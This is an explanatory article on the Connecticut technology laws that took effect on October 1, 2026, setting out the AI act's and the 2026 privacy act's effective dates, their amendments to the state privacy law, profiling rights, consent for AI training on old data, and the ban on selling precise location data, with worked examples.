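# Connecticut's technology laws of October 1, 2026, and how they fit with the state's AI act

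## What took effect on October 1, 2026, and which law each rule comes from

Parts of two Connecticut technology laws took effect on October 1, 2026. Governor Ned Lamont had approved both on May 27. Public Act 26-15 ("the AI act"), formerly Senate Bill 5, is titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), but most of it concerns artificial intelligence. Officials call it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act, though that name does not appear in the enacted text. Public Act 26-64 ("the 2026 privacy act"), formerly Senate Bill 4, is titled *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

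The rules on privacy, facial recognition, social media and the AI workforce come from two laws, and not all of them took effect on October 1. The facial recognition limits are a few paragraphs of the 2026 privacy act. The social media rules are a single section of the AI act, and that section does not take effect until January 1, 2028. The workforce measures are spread across the AI act and have half a dozen different effective dates. Press coverage in September grouped these subjects together, which could suggest that four laws started on the same day. *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026), a guide for the news site CT Mirror, came with a summary listing AI workforce development, minors' use of social media and facial recognition. *New CT laws on data privacy and AI take effect next month* (Roman, 2026), published by the public radio station WSHU, also announced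 several laws. *CT laws effective Oct. 1* (Sharp, 2026) was more precise, saying that nearly 100 Connecticut laws would "fully or partially" take effect that day.

### What each act contains

The AI act has 39 sections. It requires sellers of AI subscriptions to disclose their terms, protects employees who report dangers at companies training the largest AI models, and requires the largest image, audio and video generators to label their output. It regulates AI companions (chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user) and hiring tools (software that weighs heavily in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal). It also sets rules for how state agencies use AI and for what social media companies may show minors, and when. The rest mostly covers training, education and study, including a Connecticut AI Academy that offers online courses, a requirement that employers tell the state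 whether a large layoff is related to AI, and various reports and pilot programs.

The 2026 privacy act has 20 sections. Half create a registry of data brokers, businesses that sell or license certain personal data to others, and a way for residents to have all registered brokers delete their data with one request. Five amend the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA), the state's general consumer privacy law, which the legislature had revised in 2025 through Public Act 25-113. These five sections add the new consumer rights, ban the sale of precise location data and limit facial recognition. The remaining sections cover prices set using personal data, consumer genetic testing and the loudness of advertisements on streaming services.

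### Effective dates and compliance dates

Each section of a Connecticut act becomes law on its own effective date, which is printed in the section's opening line. The compliance date, by which someone must first do what the section requires, can be much later and usually appears in the body of the text. For example, the section on registering data brokers became law on October 1, 2026, but brokers may sell data without registering until January 1, 2027. The notice rules for hiring tools also became law on October 1, 2026, but they apply only to employers that deploy a tool on or after October 1, 2027.

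All 20 sections of the 2026 privacy act took effect on October 1, 2026. The AI act has six effective dates. Five of its sections took effect on approval, eight on July 1, 2026, and fifteen on October 1, while the other eleven take effect in 2027 or 2028. Of the fifteen October sections, six set up notices about hiring tools that nobody has to give before October 2027, and another gives a state department until December 31, 2026, to compile an inventory. The remaining eight bound someone on October 1, though one did so only in part.

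In order of the day on which someone first has to comply, the main duties run as follows.

| Duty begins | Duty | Act and section | Section became law | Bound anyone on Oct. 1, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | CTDPA reaches many smaller companies | 2025 amendments | July 1, 2026 | Yes, already in force |
| July 1, 2026 | Public schools' computer science teaching must include AI | AI act, 34 | July 1, 2026 | Yes, already in force |
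| Oct. 1, 2026 | Sellers of AI subscriptions disclose key terms before sale or renewal | AI act, 1 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models may not punish safety whistleblowers and must tell staff their rights | AI act, 2 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | Use of a hiring tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint | AI act, 13–14 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
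| Oct. 1, 2026 | Generators with over one million monthly users embed data showing that content is AI-made | AI act, 15 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | Employers filing federal layoff notices tell the state whether AI or other technology is a factor | AI act, 26 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | State treasurer publicizes the AI Academy to families in the state's baby bond program | AI act, 30 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
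| Oct. 1, 2026 | State agencies follow state policy when buying AI or using it in high-impact work | AI act, 38 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | Limits on, and disclosure of, prices set from personal data | Privacy act, 11 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | New rights over personal data and profiles | Privacy act, 12–13 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | No sale of precise location data | Privacy act, 14–15 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
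| Oct. 1, 2026 | Limits and signs for facial recognition used for security on business premises | Privacy act, 16 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Oct. 1, 2026 | Consent and other duties for consumer genetic testing companies | Privacy act, 17–19 | Oct. 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Dec. 31, 2026 | AI Academy must exist | AI act, 17 | July 1, 2026 | No, deadline later |
| Dec. 31, 2026 | Expanded inventory of AI systems in state agencies | AI act, 37 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No, deadline later |
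| Jan. 1, 2027 | Safety rules for AI companions | AI act, 4–6 | Jan. 1, 2027 | No |
| Jan. 1, 2027 | Large developers run an anonymous channel for reporting dangers | AI act, 2 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
| Jan. 1, 2027 | Data brokers must be registered to sell | Privacy act, 2 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
| Jan. 1, 2027 | University of Connecticut reports on AI and the workforce | AI act, 29 | May 27, 2026 | No, deadline later |
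| July 1, 2027 | Streaming advertisements no louder than the program | Privacy act, 20 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
| Oct. 1, 2027 | Notices to workers and applicants about newly deployed hiring tools | AI act, 8–10 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
| Jan. 1, 2028 | Limits on minors' social media feeds and notifications | AI act, 39 | Jan. 1, 2028 | No |
| March 1, 2028 | Platforms' first yearly public figures on use and parental consent | AI act, 39 | Jan. 1, 2028 | No |
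| July 1, 2028 | State opens the single-request deletion system | Privacy act, 5 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
| Aug. 15, 2028 | State starts verifying deletion requests | Privacy act, 5 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
| Oct. 1, 2028 | Brokers check for requests at least every 45 days and delete | Privacy act, 5 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
| July 1, 2029 | Brokers publish yearly counts of how they handled requests | Privacy act, 6 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |
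| July 1, 2031 | First independent audits of brokers due | Privacy act, 5 | Oct. 1, 2026 | No |

For businesses, the rules that took effect on October 1 were mostly about privacy. Stores with facial recognition cameras had new obligations that day, but teenagers' social media feeds and companion chatbots were under no new restrictions. Some of the state's own duties also started in an odd order, because the treasurer had to begin telling families about an academy that did not have to exist until the end of December.

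The state's own announcement did little to clarify the timing. On September 16, Attorney General William Tong issued a notice to consumers and businesses, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). It opens with rights that residents will have "beginning October 1, 2026". It later lists the chatbot rules and the written notices that employers must give about AI without dates, although the chatbot rules start on January 1, 2027, and the employer notices on October 1, 2027. It does give the January deadline for the broker registry. Taking the notice at face value would have done little harm to an employer, who would have prepared a year early, but a parent would have relied on chatbot protections three months before they took effect.

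### The privacy law underneath

Much of the 2026 privacy act amends the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA) and is hard to understand without it. The legislature passed the CTDPA in 2022, and it took effect in 2023. Connecticut was the fifth state with a comprehensive privacy law, according to CT Mirror (2026).

The CTDPA puts most of its duties on the *controller*, the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. A supermarket chain with a loyalty app is a controller. A cloud company that stores purchase records for the chain is a *processor*, which must follow the chain's instructions and help it comply. The shopper is a *consumer* if they live in Connecticut and are acting privately. Someone who deals with the chain only as its employee, or as a supplier's sales representative, is not a consumer.

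*Personal data* means any information linked, or reasonably linkable, to an identified or identifiable individual, such as the shopper's purchase history. It does not include data de-identified under the law's conditions or publicly available information, a category that the 2026 privacy act narrows.

The 2026 privacy act classifies some personal data as *sensitive data*, including data on race, religion, health, sexual orientation and immigration status, genetic and biometric data, and a person's location within a radius of 1,750 feet. The category also includes data from measuring the central nervous system, data on whether someone has been the victim of a crime, government identification numbers, and financial account or card details that, with any required code or password, would give access to the account.

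A controller may generally collect ordinary personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes it has disclosed, and consumers must opt out if they don't want targeted advertising, the sale of their data, or certain automated decisions. For sensitive data, the controller needs the consumer's consent before processing, and the processing must also be reasonably necessary to its purpose. Selling sensitive data requires consent as well. For children under 13, the controller must follow the federal children's privacy law instead.

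*Consent* here means a clear affirmative act showing agreement that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Accepting general terms of use does not count, nor does closing a pop-up or agreement obtained through a "dark pattern", an interface designed to impair the user's choice. The chain in the example could not get permission to scan shoppers' faces through a line in its app's terms and conditions.

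Not every business has to comply. Until the end of June 2026, the CTDPA's main threshold was the personal data of 100,000 consumers. On July 1, the 2025 amendments cut it to 35,000, roughly one resident in a hundred, and extended the law to firms of any size that process sensitive data or sell personal data. Coverage now depends on how many consumers a firm has data on and what it does with the data, not on the "revenue thresholds" mentioned in Tong's notice. Some industries are exempt because other privacy laws already regulate them.

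For small firms, the sensitive-data test probably matters more than the lower numerical threshold. A five-person rental agency that keeps applicants' driver's license numbers holds sensitive data, so on the face of the definition it is covered. So is a small app that records precise location. Facial recognition generates biometric data to identify a particular person, so the CTDPA covers shops of any size that use it on customers, unless an exemption applies.

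These thresholds apply only to the sections that amend the CTDPA. The rules on data brokers, pricing, genetic testing and streaming advertisements are free-standing, and each defines whom it binds. The genetic testing rules protect anyone physically present in Connecticut, including visitors, while the pricing rules use the CTDPA's definition and protect residents. The AI act's rules on hiring tools also use the CTDPA's definition of personal data. A company can therefore fall below every CTDPA threshold and still have duties under both 2026 acts.

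### How the bills became law

State Senator James Maroney, a Milford Democrat who co-chairs the legislature's General Law Committee, was the lead author of both bills. The AI bill was his third attempt in three years. Pluribus News reported that the first two centered on algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat people unfairly in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The Senate passed the 2024 version, but it died in the House. Speaker Matt Ritter told Connecticut Public (2024) that House members were "stuck between him and the governor". If Ritter did not call a vote, Governor Lamont would not have to threaten a veto publicly.

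Senate Bill 2 of 2025, "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence", was much weaker by the time it reached a vote. Connecticut Senate Democrats, in *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), listed its aims as transparency and accountability, workforce training, and making it a crime to share intimate images without consent. The list no longer included preventing discrimination. Maroney had first rewritten the sections on discrimination to encourage preventive steps instead of requiring them, then removed them hours before the vote, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4, shortly before midnight on May 14, 2025. Government Technology described Lamont as warming to the revised bill the next morning, but he later threatened a veto because he worried that regulation would hurt business and innovation.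 The House never took the bill up.

In 2026 Maroney focused his bill on particular uses of AI and tied it to the governor's. The General Law Committee advanced both the AI bill and the privacy bill on March 16 (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *General Law Committee Advances Bills to Strengthen Consumer Privacy and Online Safety*, 2026). Late in the session, legislators folded several other bills into the AI bill, Senate Bill 5. According to CT Mirror (2026), the labor committee supplied a provision on automated employment decisions. Two bills that Lamont backed, Senate Bill 86 and House Bill 5037, supplied plans for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could test products under lighter rules, and restrictions on social media and chatbots for minors.

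Senator Rob Sampson, a Republican, complained that the merged bill was the third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours, and other opponents wanted to leave AI to the federal government. The Senate passed the bill on April 21 by 32 to 4, the same vote as the year before, but the governor's position had changed. CT Mirror (2026) credited a deal between Lamont and Maroney with clearing the way in the House, which approved the bill by 131 to 17 on May 1. By that day, the legislature's AI Caucus was calling it the CART Act, according to Connecticut House Democrats' *AI Caucus Applauds Senate and House Passage of C.A.R.T. Act* (2026).

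The privacy bill passed more easily, though it was also amended. According to CT Mirror, the bill's main inspiration was California's Delete Act, which lets residents ask data brokers to delete their information. Business and technology groups attacked the original version. That version would also have required carmakers to print tariff costs on new cars and restricted how license plate reader data is handled under government contracts, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history. The enacted text contains neither provision, so Connecticut's new rules on plate readers come from a different law. The Senate passed the amended bill 31 to 4 on April 23. The House passed it 141 to 6 on May 4, in less than an hour, and Lamont signed it on the same day as the AI act.

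## New rights over personal data, profiles and automated decisions

The 2025 amendments to the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA), most of which took effect on July 1, 2026, gave people rights over decisions that software makes about them and required companies to disclose whether they train AI language models on personal data. Sections 12 to 14 of the 2026 privacy act, which took effect on October 1, amended the CTDPA again. They changed how much public information it covers, what people can ask a company to delete, and when a company needs consent to use old data for a new purpose.

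The 2026 act, as the Connecticut General Assembly enacted it, changes the profiling rights only by striking four redundant words. Accounts of the act often credit it with changes that the 2025 amendments made. StateScoop's *Connecticut enacts data privacy updates, new law inspired by California's Delete Act* lists expanded rights over automated profiling among the act's contents, and the law firm Proskauer (2026) adds impact assessments. The confusion may come from the committee version of the bill. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, that version would have let someone who lost a job opportunity because of automated profiling correct third-party data and have the employer decide again. Legislators removed that provision before passing the act. Public Act 26-100, a clean-up act from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), then changed the rules on data brokers and pricing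 but left sections 12 to 14 unchanged.

| Subject | Before July 1, 2026 | 2025 amendments | 2026 privacy act, from Oct. 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information outside the CTDPA | Had to meet two conditions | Either condition is enough | More exclusions, but looser conditions |
| Right to delete | Personal data from or about the consumer | No change | Adds some public information and inferences from it |
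| Consent for new uses of old data | Any incompatible purpose | Only a "material" new purpose | "Material" removed |
| Opting out of profiling for major decisions | Solely automated decisions | Any automated decision | No change |
| Challenging a profiling decision | No specific right | New rights, strongest for housing | Wording only |
| Disclosing language-model training | Not required | Required in the privacy notice | No change |
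| Impact assessment for profiling | Not required | Required for processing that begins on or after Aug. 1, 2026 | No change |

### What counts as public information

The CTDPA does not treat "publicly available information" as personal data, so a company that holds only such information about a person has very few duties to that person under the act. How broadly the law defines the term therefore matters to any firm that collects names from public records or copies text from websites.

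In 2025 the legislature broadened what counts as public information. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025), information previously had to meet two conditions: it was lawfully available through government records or widely distributed media, and the company had reason to believe the consumer had lawfully made it public. Since July 1, 2026, either condition has been enough. A homeowner's address in a land record now counts as public even if the homeowner never publicized it.

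The 2026 act keeps that structure but lists seven kinds of information that do not count as public. The broadest is personal data that a company creates by combining public information with other personal data. Suppose a furniture store looks up its customers' homes in town property records and adds each home's assessed value to the customer's purchase history. The assessed value on its own is public, but the combined record is personal data. The customer can ask to see it, correct it, and stop the store from selling it. If the store had merged only public sources, this exclusion would not apply, because neither source is personal data.

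Posts on websites and social media do not count as public information if the consumer has kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, for example by restricting them to a specific audience. If only approved friends can see a photo album, a company that copies it through a friend's account cannot defend itself by arguing that anyone may join the site. Posts that are open to everyone will usually remain public information, and the CTDPA still largely does not apply to a company that copies millions of them to train an AI model, unless it combines them with personal data.

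Under the act, intimate images known to be nonconsensual, including synthetic ones, also no longer count as public information, even if they have spread across the internet. A Connecticut resident who is identifiable in a fake nude made with AI can therefore ask any company that the CTDPA covers to delete it. The act does not specify who has to know that the image is nonconsensual. The natural reading is that the company holding it must know, in which case a complaint from the person pictured should usually be enough to put the company on notice.

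Obscene visual depictions, a term from federal criminal law, are also excluded, as are genetic data that the consumer has not made public. The last exclusion covers biometric data, such as a faceprint or voiceprint, that a business collected without the consumer's knowledge. It replaces an exclusion for biometric data collected without *consent*, so someone who knew about the collection but never agreed to it no longer benefits from the exclusion.

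The definition became looser in two other places, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) noted in its analysis of the amended bill. Information in government records no longer has to be lawfully available to count as public, and a company no longer needs reason to believe that information in widely distributed media got there lawfully. If a newspaper prints a leaked salary list, a company can treat the salaries as public without asking about the leak. The definition is probably still narrower overall, since companies combine public and private data much more often than they rely on leaked documents.

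### Deleting a profile made from public records

Before October 1, consumers could ask a company to delete personal data that they had provided or that the company had obtained about them. This was little help against a "people-search" website, which compiles a person's age, past addresses and relatives from voter, property and court records. The site's operator could answer that everything in the profile was public and therefore not personal data.

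The 2026 act extends the right to cover public information in two situations. The first is when a company has collated and combined the information into a consumer profile and offers it to users of a public website, whether or not they pay. The second is when the information is for sale, so the right also applies to a firm that sells lists directly to marketers and has no searchable website. In both, the right includes any inference drawn from the information, such as an estimate of household income based on a home's value and neighborhood.

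Under the enacted version, compiled profiles, information for sale and the related inferences can remain public information, and the only right a consumer then has over them is deletion. The committee version would have removed them from the definition of public information. That would have made them personal data for every purpose, so a consumer could also have asked for a copy, corrected mistakes or opted out of sales. A self-employed plumber who wants a people-search site to correct a listing rather than delete it therefore gains nothing from the new right if the listing contains only public records. If the site has mixed in nonpublic data, such as a phone number from a retailer's customer list, the rule on combined data applies and the plumber can demand a correction.

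A deletion request does not affect the original record at the courthouse or town hall. People must also send a separate request to each company until the state opens its single-request system for data brokers in 2028.

### New uses of old data, including AI training

During 2026, companies faced three versions of the rule on using personal data for a purpose they had not disclosed. Through June, they needed consent if the purpose was neither reasonably necessary to the disclosed purposes nor compatible with them. From July 1, the 2025 amendments limited the rule to a "material" new purpose and listed factors for judging it. On October 1, the 2026 act removed the word "material" and kept the factors, so the more permissive version lasted only three months. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis and Proskauer's guide for companies both omit the October change.

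The first factor is what the consumer could reasonably expect when the company collected the data. The company must also consider how the new purpose relates to the original one, how the new use might affect the consumer, the relationship and context in which it collected the data, and any added safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymization (storing the data so that they can't identify anyone without information kept separately).

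The rule applies to a company that wants to train a model on personal data it already holds, even though it doesn't mention AI. For example, a delivery company might have kept its customer-service chats since 2023, when it told customers that it collected them to resolve complaints. It now wants to use the chats to train a program that sends each complaint to the right team, and a chatbot that answers customers directly. It is also considering an AI developer's offer to license the chats for training a general-purpose model.

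The company should not need new consent to route complaints, because routing them is so close to resolving them, but it almost certainly needs consent to license the chats. Customers who complained about a missing parcel had no reason to expect that another company's model would be trained on their messages, and the model might repeat their names or addresses. The license would also be a sale of personal data, because the company would receive something of value for the chats, so customers could opt out. If the chats revealed health conditions or contained other sensitive data, the company would need consent for that reason too.

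The customer-service chatbot is the harder case, and the one where removing "material" could make a difference. In August the company could have conceded that the chatbot was a new and not quite compatible purpose, then argued that the change was too small to be material. Now it has to show that the chatbot is compatible with, or reasonably necessary for, resolving complaints, and it has a fair chance of doing so. The 2026 act removed the company's fallback argument but did not create a general duty to ask permission before training AI.

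Companies have other ways to avoid asking. De-identified data are not personal data, so a company can train on the chats freely if it properly strips them of identifying details, publicly commits not to restore those details, and binds any recipient to the same conditions. The CTDPA also has a long-standing exception for internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology. That exception might cover training a chatbot for the company's own customers, but it would be hard to apply to a license for an outside developer.

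Rewriting the privacy notice is a weaker solution for old data, because a sentence about AI training added in 2026 does not change what customers expected in 2023. If a company makes a retroactive material change to its privacy notice or practices, the 2025 amendments also require it to notify the affected consumers and give them a reasonable chance to withdraw consent to materially different uses of data it has already collected.

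A company that relies on consent must make withdrawing it at least as easy as giving it, and must stop processing the data within 15 days of a withdrawal. The section does not address models already trained on the data. It is an open question whether continuing to run such a model counts as processing the person's data, and the answer may depend on whether the model can reproduce that data.

Since July 1, companies have had to disclose in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train *large language models*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company must put a conspicuous link to the notice, containing the word "privacy", on its website's homepage, and must also link to the notice from its mobile app's settings. A company with no website must provide the notice through another channel it regularly uses to reach consumers, such as mail.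 The notice must show the month and year of its last update.

According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, a company need only state whether it uses personal data to train language models. It does not have to name the model or list the data, and the disclosure brings no separate right to refuse. Because the disclosure covers only language models, a company that trains an image generator or a credit-scoring system on customers' data can truthfully answer no. The disclosure is still useful as evidence. If a company admits in 2026 that it trains on personal data, and its 2023 notice never mentioned this, the Attorney General can ask whether it also trained on data collected under the earlier notice.

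### Decisions that software makes or shapes

Under the CTDPA, *profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyze or predict things such as a person's economic situation, health, reliability or behavior. Much of it is trivial, like predicting which shoes a customer will buy. The strongest rights apply when profiling contributes to a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect". These are decisions to provide or deny housing, insurance, health care, a job opportunity, a place in education, or a financial or lending service, as well as decisions in criminal justice.

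The 2025 amendments dropped access to essential goods and services from this list and added decisions that someone else makes on a company's behalf, so a landlord can't avoid the rules by having a contractor run the software. The same amendments exempted insurers and certain banks from the CTDPA altogether, so in practice the law doesn't reach every decision of the kinds listed.

A consumer can opt out of this kind of profiling in advance. The right used to be limited to solely automated decisions, so a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each result. It now covers any automated decision, so a token human check probably no longer exempts a company. A company may not deny service or charge more because someone has used a CTDPA right, but it does not have to offer a product that requires personal data it does not collect.

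Consumers can use the right of access to find out whether a company has profiled them. Since July 1, this right has expressly covered inferences about the consumer and whether the company is using profiling to make a significant decision about them. Consumers can also ask which third parties have bought their data. A company that keeps no such list for each consumer must name every third party to which it has sold personal data. Companies may withhold trade secrets from both answers. They must not disclose certain data that would help an identity thief, such as Social Security numbers or passwords, and must instead describe what they hold.

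After a significant decision, a consumer has the right, "if feasible", to question the result of the profiling, learn why it led to the decision, and review the personal data used. For housing decisions only, the consumer can also correct the data and have the company reevaluate the decision. The CTDPA does not define "feasible", so companies with complex models may claim that they cannot give a reason. That claim will be hard to defend if the company can identify which facts lowered a person's score.

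The 2025 amendments also require the company to write an *impact assessment* of profiling that it uses for significant decisions. It has to describe:

- the purpose of the profiling, its benefits and how the company means to use it
- any foreseeable heightened risk of harm to consumers, and what the company has done about it
- the main kinds of data that go in, and the results that come out
- the main kinds of data used to customize the profiling, if any
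- how the company measures performance, and the known limitations
- what it tells consumers, and how it monitors the system and protects people after launch.

The company only has to include what it reasonably knows or can obtain, and it may use one assessment for several similar operations. The CTDPA already required a *data protection assessment* for profiling that carried a foreseeable risk of certain harms, but the new duty applies whether or not such a risk is found. It covers only processing activities that begin on or after August 1, 2026, so a company may not have to assess a scoring system it has used unchanged since 2024.

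Consumers have no right to read the assessment, but the Attorney General can demand it. The CTDPA makes evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone claims that a company's data processing broke a state anti-discrimination law. The 2025 amendments let companies use personal data internally to find and correct bias that they could not otherwise detect. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterward, and they may not share it with third parties.

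### A tenant refused because of a score

Suppose Dana applies for an apartment in Hartford. The landlord, a company with 400 apartments, has its own software that predicts whether an applicant will pay rent on time, and it turns away anyone who scores below 60. Dana scores 52 because the software has matched her application to the court eviction record of another woman with the same name.

The CTDPA covers the landlord because the landlord keeps applicants' driver's license numbers. The scoring is profiling, and the refusal is a significant decision because it denies Dana housing.

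Dana first asks the landlord whether it profiled her and what data and inferences it holds about her. The landlord must make commercially reasonable efforts to verify that the request came from her. If it cannot, it may decline to act, but it must tell her so and let her provide more information. It might also withhold some information at this stage as a trade secret.

She then questions the score and asks why it led to a refusal. "Your score was too low" would hardly be an adequate answer, because it only restates the decision. An adequate answer would mention the eviction record. The provision that gives her this right has no trade-secret exception of its own, only the "if feasible" condition, so the landlord would need a reason other than the secrecy of its formula to withhold an explanation.

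When Dana reviews the data, she finds the eviction. The 2025 amendments created her right to correct this data, and the 2026 act strengthens it. The right covers only personal data, and a court record is normally public information, so in August the landlord could have argued that she had no right to correct the eviction record. Since October 1, data that the landlord creates by combining public information with personal data have counted as personal data. The false match came from such a combination, so Dana now has a strong case for correcting it.

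After correcting Dana's file, the landlord must reevaluate its decision. It may still refuse her if, for instance, her income is too low. The provision does not require a human reviewer, so running the software again may be enough. It also sets no separate deadline for the new decision and does not require the landlord to hold the apartment, which someone else may have rented by then. If the landlord ignores her, Dana can complain to the Attorney General.

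If the landlord had bought the score from a tenant-screening agency, Dana would probably have to dispute the record under federal law instead. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs many such reports, and the CTDPA exempts activity to the extent that the federal act regulates it. The Connecticut right is most useful against landlords that do their own scoring, and it does not extend to other kinds of decisions. A private coding school that rejected Dana over the same mistake would have to correct its data but not reconsider her application.

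### Requests from the Attorney General, and objections

Attorney General William Tong's office had pressed for some of the 2026 changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026) connects many of the year's CTDPA amendments to recommendations in the office's enforcement reports. MLex's *Connecticut releases annual data protection enforcement report* (2026) quotes the office as saying that, two years after the CTDPA took effect, many complaints still came from people who had tried and failed to use their rights, including the right to delete. Under the new deletion right, companies can no longer refuse a request on the grounds that the data are public, but the change does not address companies that fail to respond.

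Businesses objected mainly to the work the bill would require. CBIA, the state's main business association, called the bill a "far-reaching expansion" of regulation in *Privacy Law Expansion Has Major Business Implications* (2026) and listed new duties on profiling among its effects. The legislature had already passed those duties into law the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum judged the 2026 changes to the CTDPA less significant than those of 2023 and 2025.

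According to Proskauer, companies that compile or score public information may now need to trace where each piece of data came from to separate public information from personal data. This could be expensive for a firm with old databases from many suppliers. The firm could avoid most of the tracing by treating everything it holds about a person as personal data, but it would then have to honor access, correction and opt-out requests for information that the law still lets it treat as public.

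Privacy advocates were more satisfied. Consumer Reports (2026) strongly supported the act when Lamont signed it, and particularly praised the ban on selling precise location data and the single-request system for data brokers.

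## Location data and genetic data

Under the CTDPA, a company can usually process or sell an adult's sensitive data with that person's consent. The 2026 privacy act sets stricter rules for two kinds of data. Since October 1, companies covered by the CTDPA may not sell a Connecticut resident's precise location, with or without consent. Companies that sell DNA tests directly to the public need several separate consents from each customer, and they may not give genetic data to certain recipients at all.

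### The ban on selling precise location data

As enacted, section 14 forbids controllers to sell any consumer's precise geolocation data, and section 15 forbids third parties to do so. Neither section makes an exception for consent. The older consent rule remains in the law but now matters only for sales of other sensitive data, such as health data.

Precise geolocation data must locate a person to within a radius of 1,750 feet, about a third of a mile, and must come from GPS or similar technology. The definition has no time limit, so last year's coordinates also count. A home address that a customer types into an order form probably doesn't count, because no location technology produced it. The ban also doesn't cover the content of communications, such as a text message telling a friend where to meet, or data from utilities' smart meters.

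Federal regulators had already documented sales of this kind. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred the data broker X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data, after alleging that X-Mode sold raw coordinates that could reveal visits to medical clinics and places of worship. In January 2025 the commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and selling them without adequate consent. In Connecticut, the Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) described ongoing inquiries into geolocation data. The Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) reported that these were still open, along with inquiries into connected vehicles.

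Cases like these can depend on what people were told and whether they really agreed. Under the ban, the Attorney General only has to show that a sale took place. The drawback is that the ban also stops adults who understand the trade, and would happily make it, from exchanging their location history for money or a free app.

### What counts as a sale

The CTDPA defines a sale as a controller's exchange of personal data with a third party for money "or other valuable consideration", which can include free software or a discount. A company that gives data away for nothing has not made a sale, but it still needs consent because the data are sensitive. Proskauer describes the act as restricting access to location data as well as their sale and sharing. The enacted text bans only sales, but the definition covers much of what companies call sharing.

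There are six exclusions. A company can still pass on precise location data:

- to a processor, such as a cloud host
- to a third party, in order to provide something the consumer requested, such as a tow truck
- to an affiliate, meaning a firm under common control or with the same branding
- when the consumer directs the company to disclose the data, or intentionally uses it to deal with a third party
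- if the consumer deliberately made the data public through mass media, without restricting the audience
- as part of a merger, bankruptcy or similar deal in which the recipient takes control of the company's assets.

The exclusion for affiliates favors large companies. An independent app may not sell coordinates to an advertising firm, but a company that owns an advertising business can pass them to that business if its users have consented.

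The fourth exclusion will probably cause the most argument, because the act does not define "directs". A company could rewrite its consent screen to read "I direct you to share my location with your partners" and claim that sharing the data for payment is not a sale. If one tap on a standard screen were enough, the ban would have almost no effect, so a court would have good reason to require something closer to an instruction that the consumer set out to give.

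Government agencies count as third parties, so a company may not sell a police department a subscription to data on residents' movements. Police can still obtain location data with a subpoena. The CTDPA's general exceptions, which Public Act 26-100 restates, also let a company cooperate with police about conduct it reasonably and in good faith believes may be illegal. This exception fits a request about a particular crime much better than a paid feed covering everyone.

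Section 15 has a drafting problem. The law defines a sale as an exchange by a controller, so a third party's resale counts only if the third party is also a controller. Most buyers are controllers because they decide for themselves what to do with the data. The section may mainly serve to stop buyers from arguing that the ban applies only to the company that first collected the coordinates.

### A weather app and an advertising firm

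Suppose a free weather app reads its users' coordinates and sends them to a company that calculates the local forecast. This is not a sale, because the users asked for the forecast. The app also contains a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code from an outside vendor, in this case an advertising firm. The code sends the same coordinates to the firm, which pays the app's developer for them and uses them to build profiles for its other clients.

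The second arrangement is a sale. Users may have allowed the app to read their location when the phone asked, but Proskauer warns companies not to assume that such permission is enough. Even a separate screen that named the advertising firm and explained the deal would not make the sale lawful, though it could have in September.

Dropping the payment might not help either if the firm supplies free usage statistics in return for the coordinates, because the developer is still getting something of value. Proskauer advises looking more closely at any vendor that uses location data for its own purposes, including improving its products. It also recommends testing what data an app sends, since a developer may not know everything a vendor's code does.

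The developer could instead make the advertising firm a processor. Under the contract, the firm would use the coordinates only to choose ads for this app and would not keep them for other clients. The rules for sensitive data, including the consent requirement, would still apply.

A simpler solution is to send a less precise location. Rounding coordinates to two decimal places of a degree can move a location in Connecticut by up to about 2,300 feet, but this is risky because most users would still be within 1,750 feet of the rounded point. Rounding to one decimal place can move it by more than four miles, which is still accurate enough to show umbrella ads where it is raining. Selling the rounded coordinates is still a sale of personal data, so users can opt out.

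The advertising firm also has to change its business. It may not resell precise coordinates that it bought before October 1. It can probably still sell a label such as "frequent hiker", which doesn't reveal a person's location the way a record of a visit to a particular pharmacy on Tuesday does. The firm needs consent for a label that reveals a health condition, even if the label doesn't reveal location. It can sell counts of how many people pass a shop if it has properly de-identified them.

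The ban protects Connecticut residents wherever they travel, but not visitors to the state. Coordinates alone don't show where someone lives, so a careful firm may have to treat any phone that is regularly in Connecticut overnight as a resident's.

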